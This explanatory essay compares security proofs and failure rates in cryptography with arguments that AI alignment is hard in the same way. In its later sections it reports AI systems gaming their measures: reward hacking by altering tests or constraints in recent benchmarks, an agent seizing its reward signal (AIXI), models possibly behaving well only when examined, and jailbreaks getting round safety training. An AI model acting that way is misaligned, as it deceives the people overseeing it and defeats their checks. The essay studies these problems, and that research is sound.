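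Koblitz and Menezes add that a proof can encourage designers to remove a safeguard. Hugo Krawczyk's key-exchange protocol HMQV omitted a check on public keys that an older protocol, MQV, had included, because his proof seemed to show it was unnecessary. The proof had flaws, and some versions of HMQV were broken by the attack the check was meant to prevent. The attack is valid, although Menezes had a stake in the comparison as one of MQV's inventors.

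Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in 2006 with the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He objected more to the critics' philosophy than to their examples, and thought they misunderstood the purpose of a quarter-century of theoretical research. Ivan Damgård's reply was more conciliatory. He thought that theorists and practitioners both often overlook what a proof does and doesn't imply for a real system, and should think about it more deliberately. The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole categories of attack, and they quote Jonathan Katz's remark that rejecting such proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest".

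The critics seem to be right about most of their cases, but people who write proofs found many of the problems, often by working on the proofs. Inoue and Minematsu found OCB2's flaw by rereading its proof, and Shoup found the gap in OAEP's proof in much the same way. Nobody could have checked the Mifare card's cipher this way, because its designers had never made a claim precise enough to disprove.

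Proofs also made some of the repairs easier. With OCB2, SSH, WPA2 and Bluetooth, cryptographers could identify the step or omission that had allowed the attack, and a limited change fixed it. Manufacturers of WEP equipment, by contrast, blocked one attack after another without knowing how many were left. SIKE is the exception, and it suggests that a false assumption is the worst of these failures, because reviewers can't find it by rereading the proof or comparing the model with the real product.

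Locating a failure afterward is much easier than predicting it. Nothing in the 2002 proof pointed to SSH's length field. A reviewer who knew Vaudenay's attack on TLS padding, published the same year, would have been more likely to ask what else a receiver reveals before it checks the MAC. The flaws in the table went unpublished for seven to 14 years, and the proofs may have prolonged this by convincing people that there was nothing left to find.

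Even so, a proof leaves reviewers with less to examine. If the proof for an encryption mode is correct, they can ignore attacks that rearrange blocks and concentrate on the block cipher, the limits on its use, and whatever the model omits. Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, pointed out that attackers benefit too, because they can read the theorem and skip the attacks it rules out.

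## How often designs fail, and which failures get remembered

Nobody seems to have run the comparison that would show whether designs with security proofs fail less often than others. It would require exposing many designs, some with proofs and some without, to equally skilled attackers for equally long, then comparing the shares that broke.

Both sides of the dispute over provable security have argued from examples. Ivan Damgård wrote in 2007 that design errors usually lead to attacks that get around the hard problem, and concluded that designers should always aim for a reduction. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, objects that Damgård supported "usually" only with anecdotes. He also objects that a survey of broken schemes with proofs doesn't give the number of such schemes or the failure rate of other schemes.

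### Why famous cases can't supply the rates

People write and lecture more about broken ciphers than about ciphers that have worked for 30 years, because a break gives them more to discuss. Suppose one design in five fails, and books describe nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the survivors. Out of 100 designs, readers would hear about 18 failures and eight survivors, so they would put the failure rate near 70 percent instead of 20. This bias may be stronger for schemes with security proofs than for amateurs' ciphers, because a break of a scheme with a proof is more surprising, and people may be more likely to publish and remember it.

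Breaks that are kept secret distort the record by making weak designs look sound. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson compared cryptography with aviation, where investigators publish the cause of every crash. Governments had said almost nothing about their cryptographic failures since the Second World War. Anderson wrote that it was as if accident reports covered only piston-engined aircraft and the causes of all jet crashes were state secrets.

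Attackers also choose their targets. Bletchley Park spent years on Enigma because German military traffic was worth reading. A cipher that protects nothing valuable may stay unbroken because nobody competent has tried to break it.

### A list fixed in advance

One way to avoid most of these problems is to take a list made before the results were known and count what happened to everything on it. Bernstein did this for the 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 at the start of its post-quantum competition.

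He calls a submission broken if published work shows that its smallest proposed version is easier to break than AES-128 is by trying keys. The attack must defeat the security property that the designers claimed for the scheme itself, so software bugs and timing leaks don't count. If the cost of an attack is unclear, he counts the submission as unbroken. By 1 November 2023 the results were:

| Group | Submissions | Broken | Share |
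|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Although Bernstein had entries in the competition and has long criticized NIST's process, he lists the attack behind every classification, so others can check his count. The count probably understates the number of weak schemes, since it includes only published attacks. But "broken" covers a wide range of failures. Of the 33 broken schemes, 20 have attacks fast enough to carry out. Attackers could forge signatures for one scheme, WalnutDSA, in under a second. At the other extreme, EMBLEM fell about seven bits short of its security target, and the attack on it is far too slow to run.

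The 48 schemes in the middle row had survived about 13 months of public attack by specialists, a far harder test than the 40 hours that satisfied Schneier's client. Even so, a quarter of them were broken within the next five years.

The schemes NIST selected were broken more often than the pool it chose from. It kept ten of the 12 schemes that were later broken but only 18 of the 36 that weren't. Bernstein calculates that a random selection would do this badly less than one time in a hundred. He suggests that NIST may have favored fast schemes, which may be weaker, or that its selection drew attackers to those schemes. The second explanation would mean that even when a list is fixed in advance, the schemes on it may not be attacked equally.

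The result may also be partly luck. Bernstein notes that his calculation treats the failures as independent, although one line of attack broke four similar schemes at once. Two other schemes were nearly identical and were broken together. If each of these groups counts as one scheme, NIST chose six of the eight that failed and 24 of the 44 overall. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in five.

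### What the count says about proofs

Many of the people who designed these schemes were leading cryptographers. They worked 35 years after Goldwasser and Micali, with exact definitions and a large literature of attacks. HILA5 and NTS-KEM claimed chosen-ciphertext security, but chosen-ciphertext attacks broke both. SIKE had a reduction from an assumption that turned out to be false. The specifications of BIG QUAKE and Round2 did not meet an assumption that proofs for such schemes usually make, which is that their hash functions are independent. Mihir Bellare, Hannah Davis and Felix Günther found that these two submissions had not kept their hash functions properly separate, and recovered the session key about as fast as the legitimate receiver could.

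Training in modern theory doesn't make most new public-key designs safe. Bernstein's count doesn't show whether proofs helped, because he didn't separate the submissions that had proofs from those that didn't. Separating them usefully would be hard. As he points out, anyone can prove that a scheme is as secure as itself, so researchers would have to decide which assumptions make a proof meaningful before looking at which schemes were broken.

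A later NIST competition, for additional signature schemes, might suit such a study. NIST received 50 proposals in 2023 and accepted 40. In *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) write that NIST encouraged submitters to provide proofs but didn't require them, so the pool may include schemes with and without proofs. According to *Nobody Should Be Buying Proprietary Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Algorithms*, a consultant's article from June 2026, attackers had completely broken ten of the 40 by February 2024. NIST advanced nine to a third round in May 2026, including HAWK, which its designers have since withdrawn.

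### Other competitions

*Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) gives figures for several earlier contests, mostly for ciphers and hash functions, which normally have no reduction to a standard hard problem.

| Competition | Entries | Selected | Published breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1998–2000 | 15 | 1 | 5 entries within 12 months |
| eSTREAM (stream ciphers), 2005–2008 | 34 | 8 | 1 of the 8 selected, within months |
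| SHA-3 (hash functions), 2008–2012 | 51 | 1 | no overall count |
| CAESAR (authenticated encryption), 2014–2019 | 56 | 6 | none of the 6 selected, as of January 2024 |

The number of designs eliminated from each contest can't replace the missing counts of failed designs, because organizers also drop sound ones. For example, NIST's only complaints about Serpent, the runner-up for AES, were about its speed.

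Within about a year, attackers had broken 33 percent of the AES entries and 30 percent of the post-quantum ones. Only the second group included many schemes with reductions. Reductions could have prevented many failures in that group despite the similar rates, because public-key schemes are harder to design, since an attacker may find the hidden structure that lets the receiver decrypt. The AES rate is also uncertain. Five breaks among 15 entries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent.

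Bernstein organized CAESAR, which has the best record in the table. He filled its selection committee with experts in this kind of cipher so that they could act on suspicions that hadn't yet become attacks. He admits he can't prove that this is more reliable than picking the fastest unbroken entry, and he says only that nothing has *publicly* gone wrong with the winners.

### Why deployed systems fail

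Most people use standard ciphers built into products and never use one that lost a competition. Several researchers have studied how those products fail.

Anderson began with British cash machines. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), he recalls serving as an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks. He interviewed criminals and former bank employees, and read victims' statements. Most of the frauds he found exploited errors in implementation or management. Some banks, for example, stored a customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could write someone else's account number onto his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. The banks printed full account numbers on receipts, where thieves could find them.

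The cash machines computed PINs with DES, but the thieves didn't need to break it. Manufacturers of encryption equipment had worried mostly about sophisticated technical attacks. Only two such attacks in Anderson's collection led to losses, and he thought both could equally count as implementation failures. His cases weren't a random sample, and he was working for the plaintiffs, but later counts by other people show a similar pattern.

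*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities recorded in a public database from January 2011 to May 2014. Only 17 percent were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that implements ciphers and protocols. The other 83 percent came from applications misusing those libraries. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) analyzed 936 open-source Java applications and found that 88 percent used cryptographic functions insecurely. They also checked a sample by hand, because a misuse that a scanning tool flags may be harmless or a false alarm.

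Blessing and colleagues (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, studied eight widely used cryptographic libraries and classed 27.2 percent of their vulnerabilities as cryptographic. Another 37.2 percent were memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored message, which can occur in any program written in a language like C. According to PortSwigger's *'Complexity is an even worse enemy of security in cryptographic software'*, the study also found that cryptographic code tends to have more vulnerabilities for its size than the code of browsers and operating systems.

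*Cryptography in the Wild*, apparently a later version of that study, gives a similar share, 27.5 percent, for errors in cryptographic design and implementation. It lists side channels such as timing leaks separately, at 19.4 percent, which brings the combined share to nearly half. Recognizing a flaw can therefore take a cryptographer even when the flaw lies outside the cipher's mathematics, as the long history of padding oracles shows.

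Newer software has flaws too. The cr.yp.to blog reports that most libraries for ML-KEM, the new encryption standard, have had to patch against one family of timing attacks. According to the consultant's article, researchers in 2026 found two bugs in a library for the matching signature standard that its makers had marketed as formally verified. Semgrep's *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), a security company's review of published advisories, describes a recurring pattern in which the mathematics was sound but the code skipped a check.

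These studies count vulnerabilities without measuring the damage they cause. A bug in one application endangers that application's users, while a break of AES would endanger nearly everyone. They also cover software that mostly uses standard ciphers, after cryptanalysts spent decades weeding out weak ones, which is partly why the mathematics causes few failures today. More proofs about standard ciphers would probably prevent few current failures, but that is little evidence of what would happen if designers had no theory or ignored it.

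### The historical cases side by side

The table sorts 26 well-known designs by whether they had a security proof and whether outsiders could review them before wide use. It counts a design as having held if nobody has published a practical attack on the design itself.

| Design | Proof | Public review before wide use | Outcome | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | no | no | broken | age, operators' habits |
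| SIGABA | no | no | held in service | closely guarded machines |
| Soviet one-time pad | yes | no | partly read | factory duplicated pages |
| Merkle–Hellman | no | yes | broken | little or no use |
| A5/1, CSS | no | no | broken | short keys |
| Crypto-1 | no | no | broken | short key, very cheap hardware |
| A5/2, GEA-1, TEA1 | no | no | broken | weakened for export (A5/2 probably) |
| TEA2 | no | no | held | few people could study it |
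| WEP | no | very little | broken | cheap hardware, export limits |
| RSA with the old padding | no | yes | broken | kept for compatibility |
| RSA-OAEP | yes, later repaired | yes | held | some careless implementations |
| SSL and early TLS | not at first | mostly afterward | broken | many old options |
| TLS 1.3 | yes | yes | held | only eight years old |
| DES | no | partly | broken by key search | key deliberately shortened |
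| MD5, SHA-1 | no | mostly afterward | broken | lasted 12 and 22 years |
| AES | no | yes | held | competition among experts |
| SHA-2 | no | mostly afterward | held | feared broken after 2005 |
| OCB2, SSH variant, WPA2 handshake, Bluetooth pairing | yes | yes | broken | limited repairs were enough |
| SIKE | yes | yes | broken | false assumption |

Attackers broke 14 of the 18 designs without a security proof (78 percent) and six of the eight with one (75 percent). These percentages can't be used as failure rates, because many of the designs are well known only because they were broken. Leaving out the four that governments probably weakened on purpose changes the first figure to ten of 14, and adding a few unbroken ciphers to either group would lower that group's percentage.

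Designs with proofs also differ from the rest in the table's other columns. Designers who write proofs usually publish their work, choose adequate keys and know the standard attacks, and any of these might explain a difference in failure rates. Enigma's designers worked decades before anyone had formally defined security. CSS's 40-bit key would have been too short even with a proof. Age also matters, since TLS 1.3 has had much less time to fail than SHA-1 had.

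Single cases can still refute general claims. AES has held without a proof of this kind and SIKE broke despite having one, so such a proof is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. The same is true of publishing a design, since TEA2 has held although it was designed in secret, and Merkle–Hellman was published and broke.

Closely matched pairs of designs are more informative than the totals. TEA1 and TEA2 differ mainly in TEA1's shortened key, so the shortening very likely made TEA1 breakable. WEP and SSL both used RC4, but the 2001 attack broke only WEP, which did not hash its keys as SSL did.

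Two methods of padding RSA messages probably offer the best comparison for judging the effect of a proof. Both date from the early 1990s and use the same underlying function. PKCS #1 v1.5, which had no proof, was broken by Bleichenbacher's attack, while OAEP has held up despite a gap in its first proof. Far fewer servers ever used OAEP, however, so it had an easier test. This is only one comparison, but it favors designers who began with a definition of security.

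## The argument that AI alignment is hard in the way ciphers are hard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long compared AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, with cryptography. In *AI Alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the slides for a talk at Stanford, he says alignment is difficult like building rockets, because huge stresses break things that hold up in normal engineering, and like launching space probes, because a failure may be out of reach of repair. He also says it is "sort of like cryptography", because an intelligent search may favor unusual paths outside the designers' model of how the system behaves.

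The search he means is the AI's own search for the action that scores highest on the measure its programmers gave it. His main example is a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron beats a 99.9 percent chance, so the robot has a reason to keep pouring, even if it floods the workshop. The programmers could subtract points for everything the robot affects, but every particle's gravity affects every other particle, so every action affects everything. They could instead subtract points for any difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but then a robot that cured a patient's cancer would score better if the patient died anyway.

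Yudkowsky calls the general pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". When a penalty rules out the best-scoring plan, the new best plan is often a slight variation that barely escapes the penalty. Similarly, WEP's manufacturers made cards skip the dangerous initialization vectors, and attackers found others. But the robot is a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky chose both the repairs and the ways they fail.

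### Search without an enemy

In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI in 2017, a security professional named Coral argues that the difficulty AI alignment shares with cipher design comes less from having an adversary than from optimization, a systematic search that favors particular outcomes. This answers the objection that the comparison seems to fail because a cipher has enemies and an AI system's developers may have none.

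She imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. Testing a billion random inputs a second, it would take about 10^2,291 seconds to find the first failure, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Ordinary testing would never find the flaw, but someone who understood the program might find it in an afternoon. The encryption mode OCB2 had a flaw of this kind. Inoue and Minematsu's forgery passed its 128-bit check every time, whereas a random forgery would pass about once in 2^128 tries.

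The same reasoning applies to any process that picks inputs for their effects, even if it isn't hostile. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference website Arbital, gives an example. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its data would do science and make art. But it could get far more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted data looks random, so the AI can't compress it until it gets the key, and then the data shrinks to almost nothing. Anyone who predicts that a goal will lead to science is also predicting that nothing else scores higher, which is much harder to check than whether science scores well.

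### Removing assumptions instead of adding defenses

To protect a file of passwords, Amber suggests encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why Amber doesn't use seven keys in seven places. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of finding each key independently, seven keys would cut the risk to one in ten million. But a single bug that lets the attacker read the whole disk would expose all seven, so if that bug has a one-in-ten chance of existing, the risk stays at about one in ten. Coral would instead store only a hash of each password. The computer can hash what a user types and compare it with the stored hash, so it never needs to keep the password, and the system's security no longer depends on keeping the file hidden.

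She is equally dismissive of an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, hoping at least one is secure. She says the NSA would give the result to an intern, who would crack it in an afternoon. The forty-round knapsack that Brickell broke in an hour supports her. But stacking isn't always a mistake. If the codes are stream ciphers with independent keys, the stack is at least as strong as its strongest member, because anyone who could break the stack could also break that cipher alone by adding the other keystreams themselves. AES is a stack of ten rounds, each weak alone. The amateur's stack fails because all twenty codes are probably bad, or because he doesn't know how they interact.

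Arbital makes a similar argument about Enigma, whose reflector was an extra part that made the machine easier to break. But the plugboard was also an extra part, and it made the machine harder to break, so whether added complexity helped or hurt depended on what the part did.

Coral's alternative is a "simple, solid story about why the system is secure". To test such a story, she has Amber replace "nobody can guess the password" with two factual claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, an attacker has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of guessing a given password. The trillion-guess limit depends on further claims that can be checked: each connection allows one guess a second, there are fewer than 300,000 connections, and the attacker spends less than a month trying.

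Yudkowsky then tries to write the same kind of statement for AI. His statement is roughly that training will produce only networks with a certain property P, and that no network with P would work out how to kill its programmers. He admits that this is still too vague. He doesn't define P, which is the main idea, whereas the password story includes numbers.

Yudkowsky has more success with a smaller problem, an AI that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. He would have the system measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a person approves more, rather than rely on an argument from its developer that it couldn't improve fast enough to be dangerous. The plan still depends on measuring improvement correctly, but it doesn't depend on guessing the speed, much as a cipher that follows Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't depend on guessing what the enemy knows.

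### The argument in five steps

Put together, the argument has five premises, and the record of broken ciphers could support some of them:

1. A strong enough search finds flaws that a system's designers missed. Ciphers can be direct evidence for this, since Rejewski, Shamir and Bleichenbacher all found such flaws.
2. Designers can't reliably foresee these flaws by intuition. Ciphers can support this too. IBM's team did protect DES against differential cryptanalysis, but only after working out the attack.
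3. Patching each flaw leaves another for the search to find. WEP and the old RSA padding fit this description. OCB2 and the WPA2 handshake, which needed only limited repairs, do not.
4. A design holds up only if there is a simple argument for its safety. Ciphers can test this claim, and AES is the hard case, because its designers' proof covers only certain attacks.
5. Advanced AI applies this kind of search to the goals and restrictions people give it. Nothing in the history of ciphers can support this, because it is a claim about AI.

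If all five are true, nobody can make advanced AI safe by intuition and repair alone.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an online essay, argues that AI alignment is hard in the way ciphers are hard, without assuming that the system is hostile. If a safety plan depends on a false assumption, a system that learns better than people do is more likely to discover this, so its developers would be safer if it learned less well. They are then working against their own system's abilities, as a cipher's designer works against a codebreaker's. Critics reply that the laws governing training aren't trying to outwit anyone. Experiments on trained systems are also relevant to the dispute.

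Even if all five premises hold, the argument doesn't show that the theory has to come first. Developers could build a system, watch it fail and work out the theory afterward, as cryptographers did. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the 2017 dialogue, extends the argument to any complex system under strong optimization pressure, and Coral insists that nobody can add robustness at the end. But she accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is reasonable for software that can't do much harm. A reader goes further in a comment on the sequel, noting that banks tolerate some fraud because preventing it would cost more.

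The conclusion that theory must come first also depends on the premise that people could not recover from an early failure. This is the point of the space-probe comparison, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely on heavily in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human at almost everything. *A Cursed Problem*, the online supplement to the book's tenth chapter, defines the task as "getting useful work from an artificial superintelligence", reliably and without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at this.

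They compare AI alignment to computer security, space probes and the Chernobyl disaster. They use Chernobyl to illustrate the danger of fast processes with narrow margins. The lesson they draw from computer security is that an attacker with enough time will find the one case in billions that breaks a system, so a design has to survive conditions that would almost never arise by chance. They conclude that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence with anything like present knowledge, and want an international ban.

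Ciphers are poor evidence for the claim that there will be only one attempt. After every recorded failure, people could design another cipher. The Soviet pads come closest to an exception, since new pads couldn't protect the telegrams the Americans already had.

### Wei Dai and the missing attacks

Wei Dai, who described the SSH flaw behind the later BEAST attack, draws a more modest lesson in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) from an internship in the cryptography research department of a large software company. Someone in another department had invented a pseudorandom number generator for a product and rejected the standard advice to use an established one. None of the department's three permanent cryptographers specialized in breaking such generators, so the job went to Dai, who had no experience of it. Dai quickly found a way to predict the generator's future output from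 its past output, and the inventor gave up.

Dai thinks people working on alignment are just as overconfident about philosophy, especially metaethics, the study of what values and morality are. Dai argues that if there are objective moral truths, an AI should find and follow them rather than be aligned to human values, but if there are none, building an AI to look for them could be disastrous. Developers who never think about the question may still build one of the answers into their design.

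In cryptography, a working attack ends the argument. Dai points out that philosophy has almost no "clean attacks" of this kind. A critic can usually show only that an idea has a strange consequence, and its author can accept the consequence. Philosophy also has no equivalent of standard cryptographic libraries, so someone who gives up a bad idea has no well-tested one to use instead.

One commenter asked how the analogy still held, given these differences. Dai answered that people in both fields are prone to overconfidence. The anecdote supports this for cryptography, but the evidence for philosophy has to be indirect, such as the number of people who confidently hold incompatible views.

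Formal proposals are a partial exception. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. According to Arbital, Hutter expected AIXI's creators to control the signal, until a student, Nick Hay, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of it. Because Hutter had specified the agent exactly, people could agree that this followed. People could check the error in OCB2's proof in the same way because the proof was exact. Making errors checkable is a good reason to formalize a safety proposal, even if nobody expects to prove it safe.

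### Safety training as an arms race

Clean attacks on today's language models are easy to find. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of how to behave, including which requests to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets around this safety training, and anyone can check whether it works. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the contest between attackers and developers with the history of computer security.

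They argue that developers mostly patch each jailbreak after someone finds it, and that finding a new one takes much less work than building a defense. One study they cite tested nine kinds of attack against four defenses and found the defenses generally ineffective. They also object that developers add safety after the main training, so the fine-tuning leaves many inputs uncovered. They warn that passing a test may mean little, because malicious software often behaves well when it detects that someone is examining it, and an AI system could do the same.

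Their best example of a solution is memory safety. In languages such as C, a program can accidentally write past the end of its assigned storage, and attackers use this to take control. Such errors account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities, and decades of defenses haven't ended them. Languages such as Rust and Python largely prevent them by design. This supports removing a whole class of flaws at once, which does more than patching individual flaws but falls far short of proving a system secure.

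Williams-King and colleagues call for using formal methods on systems whose failure would be catastrophic. These methods use mathematics to show that a system meets its specification. They cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduced its errors to 0.01 per thousand lines, or about four in total. An average professional program of that size would have 6,000 to 20,000 errors. These figures are better evidence that money and care reduce errors than that formal methods do.

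They acknowledge that the theorems people most want about AI involve human intentions, which are hard to formalize. Alignment has no agreed definition comparable to Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secrecy. Without one, a proof about an AI system might be correct and still leave out what matters, as Lindell's proof for Bluetooth did.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

People draw two conclusions from the comparison with ciphers. The stronger one is that nobody should build advanced AI until a theory explains why the design is safe. The weaker one is that nobody should rely on an idea for anything important until others have tested it thoroughly.

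Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to the strong conclusion, while Dai's post argues only for the weak one. In a footnote, Dai explains that "don't roll your own crypto" has only ever meant that people shouldn't deploy a cipher without extensive review and a consensus that it is probably secure, not that they shouldn't invent one. Arbital is in between. It recommends formal arguments wherever they are available but accepts RSA, whose security is unproven.

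The weak conclusion needs much less support. It follows from the first two premises, that a strong search finds flaws and that designers don't foresee them, and from the fact that some failures do serious harm. It doesn't depend on patching never ending or on an AI resembling a codebreaker. AES satisfies this conclusion because it has withstood years of public attack.

In practice, though, the weak conclusion could be nearly as restrictive as the strong one. Cryptographers can reach a consensus on a cipher because a working attack proves it insecure and because they can attack the finished design before anyone depends on it. If a safety plan relies on a disputed philosophical claim, review may never produce a consensus. Dai therefore suggests looking for plans that would have acceptable results under every plausible position, and supporting a pause in AI development if nobody can find one.

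## How optimization of an AI resembles and differs from a codebreaker

Evidence that advanced AI will search for flaws in its goals and restrictions has to come from AI systems, and it depends on the kind of search. During training, a program adjusts a model to raise the model's score. After training, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by issuing commands) searches for actions that will complete its task. People also search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

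| | Codebreaker | Training | AI agent at work | Person attacking an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the search | a secret or a forgery | a higher score | a completed task | a forbidden output |
| What the search can change | inputs | the model itself | the agent's actions and sometimes its surroundings | inputs |
| What counts as success | usually one exact answer | anything that scores well | anything that passes as completion | any of many outputs |
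| How the other side can respond | replace the cipher, but not recall old messages | change the score and retrain | stop the agent, if somebody notices | block the attack, unless the model is downloadable |

Training adjusts a model to improve its score, whereas a codebreaker sets out to find a break. In the usual method, gradient descent, a program estimates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the score, shifts them all slightly to improve it, and repeats this many times. Training reinforces a trick only if the model happens to try something like it and scores better as a result. If honest work is the easier way to score well, training reinforces that instead.

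Codebreakers also cannot change the cipher they attack, while training changes the system itself. Developers decide what the search rewards, which a cipher designer cannot do with an enemy, but a mistake in the score can become part of the model's behavior. By contrast, Shamir's attack on the knapsack cipher exposed a flaw without making the cipher any worse.

An AES key is one of at least 2^128 possibilities, and a guess with one wrong bit is useless. A request to summarize an article has an enormous number of acceptable answers, so training is much more likely to find one. But while a program can check a key by decrypting a known message, no program can check exactly whether a summary is good, so developers have to train on an approximate score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as a lossy compression of what people want.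 A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and training then favors whichever is easier to produce.

The order of moves differs too. A codebreaker moves last, so American codebreakers could work until 1980 on telegrams that the Soviets had sent in the 1940s. While a model is in training, the developer moves last, and can test it, discard it and train another. The developer loses this advantage by publishing the model for anyone to download, or if the model does something irreversible. How closely AI development resembles codebreaking therefore depends heavily on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity will get only one attempt.

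### Pope's objection

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning, mainly because training has no opponent who adapts. A defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers learn to get around it. But if a training method produces a model with acceptable values 99 percent of the time, gradient descent will not change afterward to make the method fail. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

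Pope also thinks machine learning is too strange for lessons from other fields to carry over. Engineers can often swap components of a neural network without changing what it does, but doing the same to a rocket would ruin it. He adds that nobody raises children on security principles, and that we don't conclude nobody has good values just because torture or starvation could make anyone behave badly. He thinks whether a system steers toward or away from the inputs that would corrupt it matters more than whether such inputs exist. He accepts that users attack deployed models, but says ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself.

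One reader replied that Pope had misunderstood the term "security mindset". Schneier meant the habit of asking how something could fail, and he applied it to ant farms sold by mail as well as to software, so the habit doesn't depend on neural networks resembling ciphers. Another reader took Pope's side and added that security experts have an incentive to raise alarms, since people forget the false ones and remember those that came true. If so, the same selection effect distorts both the record of broken ciphers and the advice drawn from it.

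Pope is right that training doesn't adapt to defeat a good method, but his 99 percent is the share of training runs that turn out well, and nobody searches through training runs for the bad one. If a model behaves well on 99 percent of inputs, an attacker can look for the other 1 percent. Even for training runs, 99 percent may not be enough if developers do many of them, since the chance that 100 independent runs all turn out well is only about 37 percent. Pope suggests training several models and having them check one another, but this helps only if they don't share the same flaw. Coral objected to hiding seven keys on one disk for the same reason.

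Pope also argues that alignment researchers seldom get a clear signal that something is broken. One case is the worry that patterns could form inside a search and persist by exploiting its weaknesses. Someone built a small example with 16 dimensions in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini tried a version with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results. Real models have billions of dimensions, and researchers drew different conclusions from the two experiments. Brickell's solution of the forty-round knapsack, by contrast, clearly showed that the cipher was broken.

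### When a score stops tracking quality

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when answers are optimized too hard for a reward model's score. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on its preferences. They then optimized answers for a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which stood for true quality.

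The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that scores highest. True quality then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

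Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16, although the small model scores the winning answer higher. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise its score. The formula in that case is R = d(α − β log d).

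Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the small model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it would keep giving longer answers higher scores after length had stopped helping. Random errors in the score would not by themselves explain the decline. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves of the same width, every two extra points of score would still bring one point of quality on average.

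So a search can find a designer's mistakes even though nobody is trying to exploit them. But this search differed from codebreaking in several ways. Quality declined gradually, and a developer who could measure it could have stopped at the peak. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Better codebreakers generally break more ciphers, but when the model being trained had 6 billion parameters, it exploited the score no more than when it had 1.2 billion. The researchers tried only those two sizes.

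Gao and his co-authors calculated that repairs would also help. If the training were divided into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final quality would rise by βd log k, so each doubling of k would add the same amount. WEP's manufacturers got no such steady gain from their patches. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which the researchers thought were too weak to manipulate the score actively, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

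### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can run programs and edit files, which gives them more ways to raise a score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model may alter a test or find an answer that someone left accessible. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of attempts that exploited a loophole ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change the constraints they had to meet, especially on harder versions of a task.

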